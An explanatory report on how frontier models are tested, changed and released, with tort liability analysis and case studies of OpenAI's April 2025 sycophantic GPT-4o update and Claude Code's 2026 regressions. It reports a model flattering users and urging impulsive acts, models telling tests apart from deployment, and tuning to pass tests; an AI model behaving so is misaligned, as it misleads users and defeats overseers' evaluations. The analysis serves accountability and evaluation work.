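# Practical deployment controls for frontier AI models: testing, change documentation and liability

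## How frontier models are trained, changed and released, and who can be held liable

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. A deployer is a company that puts the model into a product or service. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it develops the GPT models and runs ChatGPT, the chatbot that uses them. Other deployers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers.

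Developers can test a model before outsiders use it and record what they change afterwards. Courts can make developers pay when the model causes harm. The effect of each control depends on when in a model's life it applies and which part of the system has changed.

### From training to retirement

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which entered ChatGPT in May 2024, has gone through nearly the whole sequence. It began with pre-training, often the stage that takes the most computation and data, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The model works through a very large collection of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts its weights whenever it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections inside the network. GPT-4o's data ran to October 2023 and included web pages, code, mathematics,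 images, audio and video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which reports the company's tests and the risks it found. OpenAI filtered some harmful material out of the data but found that most effective testing and mitigation comes after pre-training, because a data filter cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights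 determine much of the result. OpenAI also used post-training to make GPT-4o refuse to identify people by their voices. An early version refused in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the released version in 98%.

More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Ten people worked on unfinished versions at the start, and 65 used the voice mode in the iPhone app at the end. GPT-4o was already in ChatGPT by then, so testing and release overlapped. Developers often release models in stages because of this overlap, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organisations had access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and API users to follow within days. OpenAI kept the model's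 strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after releasing it. During the model's first year in ChatGPT, the company issued five major updates under the same name, each with new post-training. It withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, restored it after some paying users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In announcing the retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. API customers had longer to use it. Many of them call a snapshot, a dated version that stays the same until OpenAI retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the first GPT-4o snapshot.

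OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. Anthropic has also committed to keeping the weights of retired models, but it acknowledges that outside researchers lose access to those models. This also makes it hard for an injured person's expert to repeat a conversation on a retired model.

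### What can change after release

The weights are only one layer of what a user interacts with. A company can change the other layers separately, often within hours and without further training. The examples below come from GPT-4o's documentation and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to ChatGPT.

| Layer | What it does | Example | Does a new version name normally signal a change? |
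|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Largely determine how the model behaves | Five GPT-4o updates with new post-training | Yes, though ChatGPT has had new weights under old names |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message | A more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, January 2026 | No |
| Harness | Supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and settings | Removal of the "canvas" editing tool from GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | No |
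| Default settings | Fix, for example, how long the model reasons before it answers | Shorter standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, January 2026 | No |
| Safety filters | Block certain requests or outputs | A classifier that stops GPT-4o from speaking in an unapproved voice | No |
| Serving software | Sends each request to a model and selects the words of the answer | Routing of conversations that show acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | No |

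In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises API customers that it will not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and that an updated version will receive a new ID. A new ID is therefore good evidence of new weights. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which picks each word from the probabilities that the model computes. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these parts occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, so an unchanged ID is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

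Developers sometimes change a released model by accident. When OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, it accidentally shortened the "extended" setting too. It restored that setting 25 days later, on 4 February. Customers who had chosen the extended setting because they needed careful answers saw the same model name throughout.

### Kinds of test

Developers use several kinds of test, and a good result on one is compatible with a bad result on another.

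- A capability test measures what a model can do, including dangerous things that the developer hopes nobody will ask of it.
- A safeguard test measures whether the protections hold when someone tries to get round them.
- A behavioural test measures what the model tends to do in ordinary or difficult situations, such as whether it flatters users or exceeds its instructions.
- In expert hands-on testing, experienced people spend time with the model and judge whether its behaviour seems right.
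- In an A/B test, a small number of users receive the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares their ratings and usage.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra contains results of the first three kinds. On capability, OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. On safeguards, it found Astra harder to trick into forbidden answers than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On behaviour, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

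All of these results are subject to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use. The report adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A test also covers only the weights, prompt, settings and filters in place that day, and a later change to any of them can make the result out of date. Monitoring after release catches some of what tests miss. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content.

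### Who pays for a harmful answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a customer chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. A customer asks how much of a prescription drug to take. The chatbot gives ten times the safe dose, the customer takes it, and the injury costs $100,000. The customer cannot sue the chatbot because American law does not treat an AI system as a person, so the claim has to be against a human being or a company (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*).

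The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The customer must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused damage, and that the connection between the two was close enough. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain that courts look to industry standards when they decide what reasonable care required. If other developers routinely test medical answers and the defendant did not, the omission counts against it.

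Under strict liability, the customer would not have to prove that the defendant was careless, because the defendant is liable even if it took every precaution. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to extend it to others.

Product defect law lies somewhere between the two. It makes a product's maker liable for flaws in manufacture, design or warning. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), only manufacturing defects still attract truly strict liability. For a design defect, the customer must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and for a warning defect, that the warning was inadequate. Both tests are close to negligence. A wrong dose from a chatbot looks more like a design or warning defect than a manufacturing one, because every copy of the model has the same weights. When van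 der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was also unsettled whether software on its own is a "product", though most courts that had faced the question seemed to think it was not.

The customer must prove causation under any of these rules. The basic test is whether the injury would have happened anyway. If the customer had decided on that dose before asking the chatbot, the claim probably fails. The injury must also have been foreseeable.

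The likely defendant depends on where the error came from. If the training data listed this drug's dose as ten times too high, every deployer of the model would get the same wrong figure. The developer would be the obvious defendant, for preparing the data carelessly or not testing the model's answers. The pharmacy may still have to explain why it let patients use the model without checking it.

If the model gives the right dose when called directly, and the error comes from an outdated dosing table in the pharmacy's system prompt, the pharmacy becomes the main defendant. This fits the principle of the least-cost avoider, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) apply this principle to deployers. They argue that deployers should be liable for design flaws and foreseeable failures in their own applications,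 but that liability for sophisticated misuse they could not reasonably anticipate should shift to the user.

A user might also misuse the chatbot, for example by posing as a hospital nurse to get it to name a dangerous dose, then giving that dose to a relative. The relative's first claim is against the user. Courts that follow the modern trend reject a claim against the developer or the pharmacy if such misuse was unforeseeable, though van der Merwe and colleagues observe that AI companies' own public warnings about misuse make it hard to argue that it was. If the misuse was foreseeable, the company is liable in negligence only if a jury finds that it didn't take adequate care against it. Other courts may refuse such claims altogether, as some have done with claims against gun manufacturers.

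To tell these versions apart, the customer's lawyers need to know which weights, prompt and filters were running on the day. Without a record of changes, a good claim can fail for lack of proof.

Often more than one party is at fault. Say a jury assigns 10% of the fault to the customer, who ignored the label on the bottle, 60% to the pharmacy and 30% to the developer. Nguyen and colleagues set out the competing American rules:

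- Under comparative negligence the customer's share comes off the total, which leaves $90,000. Under contributory negligence any fault on the customer's side reduces the claim to nothing. Many states take a middle course and bar only victims whose share reaches 50% or 51%.
- Under proportionate liability the pharmacy owes $60,000 and the developer $30,000, so if the pharmacy is bankrupt the customer gets only $30,000. Under joint and several liability the customer can collect the whole $90,000 from the developer.

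The companies can shift the final cost between themselves with an indemnity, a contractual promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the developer has indemnified the pharmacy against errors in the model, the pharmacy pays the customer and then recovers the money from the developer.

The percentages may be less stable than the arithmetic makes them look. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants written accounts of harm involving AI, and 36% assigned some of the blame to the AI system itself. After the researchers explained that the system could not bear fault, participants shifted that blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases in which they had blamed the AI, depending on how the cases were counted. That range is very wide, and the participants were reading short scenarios online, not hearing evidence in court. Still, the result suggests that an injured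 customer could lose money because nobody can sue the machine.

### Faults in training and harm before release

A training-time failure is a fault that comes from the training data, the reward signals or another training choice, whenever it appears. The misplaced decimal point is one, even if it first harms a patient a year after release. Harm before release is damage to outsiders while the developer is still training or testing the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe an invented case in which researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. This harm need not involve a training-time failure, since the model did what the researchers asked and the containment failed.

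This kind of harm can arise from the testing itself, so tests that only have to be complete by the release date come too late to prevent it. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. Unlike the pharmacy's customer, the victims have never used the model and have no contract with its developer. They can still sue for negligence, because a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

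Supporters of these controls admit that each has limits. Curl and Rozenshtein consider "safe enough" extremely difficult to define and warn that developers may tune models to pass the required tests without making them safer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a company cannot pay damages beyond its means, which weakens liability as a deterrent to the largest harms. A stricter alternative is to forbid release until the developer can offer a safety guarantee, meaning a proof, under stated assumptions, that the system cannot cause a specified harm or will cause it with at most a stated probability. What can testing, change records and liability achieve, compared with requiring such a guarantee?

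## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o's weights to ChatGPT users, then withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI had run its usual release tests on the update, and most of the results were good. The company later explained in some detail what had gone wrong, and employees gave reporters their own version, so the fault can be traced through each test.

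### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. In its release note, the company said that GPT-4o was better at saving memories and at solving science and engineering problems, and mentioned "subtle changes" to the way it responds. Complaints began at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which the paper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

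OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the effect. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous weights. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the older version first and paying users were due to follow on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025). The faulty version had been in wide use for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement on the episode.

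### How the fault got into the weights

OpenAI often builds an update by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them in one model and evaluating that model again. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

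An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer earns 0.8 from the main signal and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 15% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.56. If they make up 45%, the honest answer scores 0.62 and the flattering one 0.68, so training pushes the model towards flattery. Three changes that each raised the share of user ratings by 15 percentage points would look harmless when tested separately but cause the fault when combined. OpenAI's account does not give the real proportions.

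There was already evidence that training on human approval is risky. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which are trained to predict the answers people will prefer. These models often scored a convincing sycophantic answer higher than a more accurate one that contradicted the user. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

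Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator suggested a different cause. He claimed to have extracted the system prompt used with the update, compared it with the one used after the rollback, and found differences that could explain the flattery. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday night as a fix, so the two prompts would have differed whatever the original cause was. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also states that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does. On the available evidence, this was a training-time failure.

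### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations measure how a model does on prepared sets of questions and conversations, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The April update generally did well on them, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

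The omission is hard to excuse on scientific grounds, because Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's own Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that the document had an entire section on it. Such a rule does little if the developer doesn't test whether a model follows it before release. Anthropic's test could also count against OpenAI in a negligence claim.

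The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. These tests were not mainly designed to catch a model praising a bad idea to please an ordinary user. OpenAI had some evaluations for deception and for hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases.

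The A/B test gave a misleadingly good result. OpenAI's engineers had created many candidate versions and tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on some users. A version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But someone who enjoys flattery will rate a flattering model highly and return to it. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that it had just added to the training reward, so the test could not serve as an independent check on whether that reward was a good one.

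Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and some of them told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had to weigh this subjective warning against good quantitative results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel before the release to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference would matter in court because a harm is easier to prove foreseeable if staff had already named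 it.

More testing of the same kind would probably not have prevented the release. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and no firm rule for what to do when experienced testers disagreed with the metrics. It admitted that its review of general behaviour was less robust and formal than its review of the safety risks it already tracked.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI admitted that it had not actively announced the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It made several promises in its account of 2 May:

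- It would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.
- In some cases it would run an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

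OpenAI's announcements improved. In August 2024 it had announced a GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it did not yet have a good way to describe how the answers differed. On 12 May 2025, ten days after making its promises, it announced a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions about when to generate images. In March 2026 it told users that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe".

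OpenAI's records of model changes still had gaps. In January 2026 it cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the model release notes mention this only in an entry dated 4 February. The August copy of those notes omits a June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant. The system card for the next release links instead to an entry in a second log, the ChatGPT release notes. Anyone who wants a full history of changes has to combine several documents.

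OpenAI describes known limitations much less often. Between May 2025 and August 2026, only two entries in the model release notes, both from June 2025, had a section on them. In one, OpenAI warned that a voice update could reduce audio quality and produce sounds resembling advertisements or background music. In the other, it listed features that the o3-pro model did not support. When GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 7 October 2026, the entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covered new features and availability but no weaknesses in the model's behaviour. OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce updates, but not its promise to explain their limitations in the same place.

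Model names are also still ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for two models released that August, explains that "GPT-5.6 Sol" was a new version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations but still the July version in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI distinguishes the two versions by month in the card. A user who complains about "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore needs to give the product and date to identify the weights.

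OpenAI published sycophancy measurements with GPT-5 in August 2025. It tested each model on a fixed set of messages that resembled real conversations and could elicit a bad response. On this test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common with the standard GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

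These results need some care because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery that the scoring method detects and keep subtler forms. The A/B result is stronger evidence than the fixed test because the messages came from real users, but OpenAI described it as preliminary. Some outside evidence supported a broader improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that, in October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

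Later system cards make the trend hard to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) include no sycophancy score, and neither do the safety results for the August 2026 models. All three include results on mental health and emotional reliance, which OpenAI had by then added to its standard safety evaluations. Those tests cover some of the worst consequences of sycophancy but would not necessarily catch a model that praises a bad business plan.

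It is less clear whether behaviour problems now block launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 although it did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 Instant on the offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed a larger decline. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its responses complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in tests with real users and promised to investigate after launch why the two results differed.

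That decision resembles the one of April 2025, because OpenAI again gave more weight to good results from live users than to a warning from another test. OpenAI had a stronger case this time because it checked live conversations for harmful responses as well as popularity, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model did better than the May 2026 version, which had scored 85.2%. OpenAI never stated how large a decline would stop a release, so outsiders cannot say that it broke its promise. The decision does show that a measured decline on a serious behaviour does not automatically stop a release.

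OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). These were selected partners, not ordinary users who volunteered for an alpha phase. The model release notes do not mention an opt-in alpha, though OpenAI could have run one without listing it there.

### What a rollback can and cannot undo

The rollback returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. The company adjusted GG's system prompt, but did not release GPT-5, which it had trained specifically to be less sycophantic, until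 August.

The harm from that delay is uncertain. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The count does not establish which version each person used or whether the chatbot caused the crisis. Both questions also arise in the lawsuits over GPT-4o's design.

Removing GPT-4o altogether was also difficult, because some users were attached to it. The paying users who got it back after the GPT-5 launch had wanted more time to move their creative work or preferred its warmth, and OpenAI used their feedback to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. GPT-5.1 Instant followed in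 November, with a more conversational style and slightly worse results on emotional reliance. OpenAI was clearly still under the commercial pressure that had favoured HH, although the timing does not prove a connection between that pressure and the new model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users began building their own versions when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT.

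OpenAI could withdraw HH only because ChatGPT is a hosted service, with the weights on computers that the company controls. OpenAI had kept the March weights and could direct everyone's messages to them without asking users to do anything. But rolling back the weights helps only when the weights are at fault, which was not the case with Claude Code in spring 2026.

Withdrawal is harder when a developer has published a model's weights. The developer cannot reliably recall the model, so it has to find serious faults before publication. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customise them on their own infrastructure. If one of them had HH's fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it could not delete existing copies or make anyone install the correction. It also could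 not repeat its quick fix of 27 April, because each operator controls the system prompt. However, an organisation that runs its own copy does not receive a faulty update unless it chooses to install one.

In December 2025 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to request safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to a press release from the State of Connecticut. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the demands included policies on sycophantic outputs and recall procedures with "provable track records of success". A company that hosts its models can work towards such a track record by keeping earlier versions ready and practising the switch back to them. A company that has published its weights can stop offering the download and ask people to stop using their copies.

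## Claude Code in spring 2026: behaviour changed while the weights stayed the same

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributed the problems to three changes in the software around the models. The changes also affected a related product, Claude Cowork, and a kit for building other agents, but not Anthropic's API. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the model weights did not change, so rolling back the model, as happened with GPT-4o, would not have helped.

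### Three changes in seven weeks

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices and a selector to remind them, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

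On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper and quicker to resume a session after more than an hour's break. Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier reasoning. A cache saves reprocessing the same text, but it drops a conversation after a period of inactivity. Since the model would have to reprocess a resumed conversation anyway, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn.

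If a developer asked Claude Code to repair a payment system and returned to the session after lunch, then ten turns later the model's context would still show that it had changed a rounding rule, but not the reasoning behind the change. The model might then undo the change or repeat the work. If the developer sent a message while the model was in the middle of a step, even the reasoning behind that step was deleted. The deletions also kept requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

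The last change came on 16 April, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. The new model was wordier than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt: 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which the model opens a file or runs a command) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more. In further tests, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

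The complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different users on different dates. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the most detailed complaint, an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo found that Claude Code had stopped reading several files before making a change and had begun to edit straight away. According to InfoQ, the analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden part of the model's reasoning from view without reducing it. The shift Laurenzo described began in late February, before the effort cut. The analysis is good evidence that the tool's behaviour changed, but the three changes may not fully explain that shift.

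### Why the checks missed the faults

In its tests, Anthropic measured a small loss of quality from the effort cut and judged that shorter waits were worth it. Many users disagreed. The company had disclosed the change in the changelog and in a pop-up, though Nolan reports that many users felt it had not highlighted the change.

The caching bug went unnoticed through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that ran without pausing would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

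Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks, and scores did not fall on any evaluation in the chosen set. It found a drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations.

In response Anthropic promised several new controls:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the line-by-line ablations.
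- Changes that could reduce the quality of answers will go through a soak period, in which they run for a while before wider release, and then a gradual rollout.
- More employees will use exactly the version that customers have.
- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the related code. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 that wider context, the model found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

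The new rule for prompts would probably have stopped the length limit, since one of the broader evaluations detected the loss. The other controls are less certain to catch a bug like the cache bug. Staff on the public version would have encountered it only after a long break, and the display experiment might still have hidden it. A soak period helps if someone compares users with and without the change, including in long, interrupted sessions. One drawback of gradual rollout is that two customers using the same model name may get different behaviour on the same day.

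Anthropic had made similar promises seven months earlier in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes faults in the software that served its models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Unlike the 2026 faults, these affected API customers.

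Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company's first public account was incomplete. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quoted a notice of a fault that had lasted 56.5 hours, but the later investigation traced the trouble back to 5 August. Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that customers use. Those measures check how servers run a model, so they might not reveal a badly chosen prompt or a session that loses its history.

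### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

A 3% loss is small enough to be hidden by ordinary variation between test runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are a sample from a larger population, which lets a developer calculate in advance how many tasks it needs to detect a loss that small.

Say that Claude Code passes 70% of coding tasks and that a new prompt lowers this to 67%. The developer gives each version its own random sample of tasks. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of tasks for each version is

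n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The square bracket equals 0.21 + 0.2211, or 0.4311. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.0009 gives about 3,760 independent tasks per version. A test of 50 tasks has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points.

A paired test needs far fewer tasks. The developer gives both versions the same tasks and looks only at those where the results differ, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. If d is the share of tasks with different results, the formula becomes

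n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the new version fails where the old one passed on 6.5% of all tasks, and passes where the old one failed on 3.5%, d is 10% and the developer needs about 860 tasks. If d is 20%, the developer needs about 1,730. If the two versions' results were unrelated, d would be about 43% and the advantage would disappear.

Some disagreements are unrelated to the change, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, found that in paired comparisons this randomness typically outweighs the noise from the choice of questions. Developers can reduce the randomness by collecting several answers per question, as Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals* explains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas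 for error bars are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. A developer that runs 20 independent evaluations at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. Anthropic found its 3% drop on one evaluation from a broader set and did not publish the number of tasks or the margin of error. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared with two models, but outsiders cannot rule it out. Removing the line was still sensible, since the only downside was some extra words.

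Rare faults are even harder to detect. If every request misrouted in the 2025 routing error had failed, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have lowered a 70% pass rate by only 0.56 points. Detecting a drop that small with separate samples takes more than 100,000 tasks per version. At the peak rate of 16%, about 280 tasks per version would have been enough. Finding such faults by searching logs for misrouted requests or stray Thai characters takes much less work than measuring average quality.

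### How developers record changes

The most basic record is the model's name. Anthropic put a date in the API names of models before the 4.6 generation, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. A shorter alias, claude-sonnet-4-5, points to the latest dated snapshot, so customers who need a fixed model need the full name. Names from the 4.6 generation onwards have no date but also refer to a fixed snapshot.

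Even a fixed model name does not always identify the model that answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some sensitive topics instead. A customer who records only the name of the requested model would attribute those answers to the wrong model.

Anthropic's retirement notices describe each model as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. A legacy model receives no more updates, and a deprecated one still works, though Anthropic no longer recommends it. Customers can download a record of the models they have used. Those who use a model through another company's cloud have to check that company's retirement dates separately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives the release date, the earliest retirement date (9 June 2027) and links to the system card, a list of differences from Fable 5.1 and the system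 prompt for claude.ai and the Claude apps. Publishing prompts lets outsiders compare versions, but the harmful length limit was in the prompt of a different product, Claude Code. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed the Claude Code prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one.

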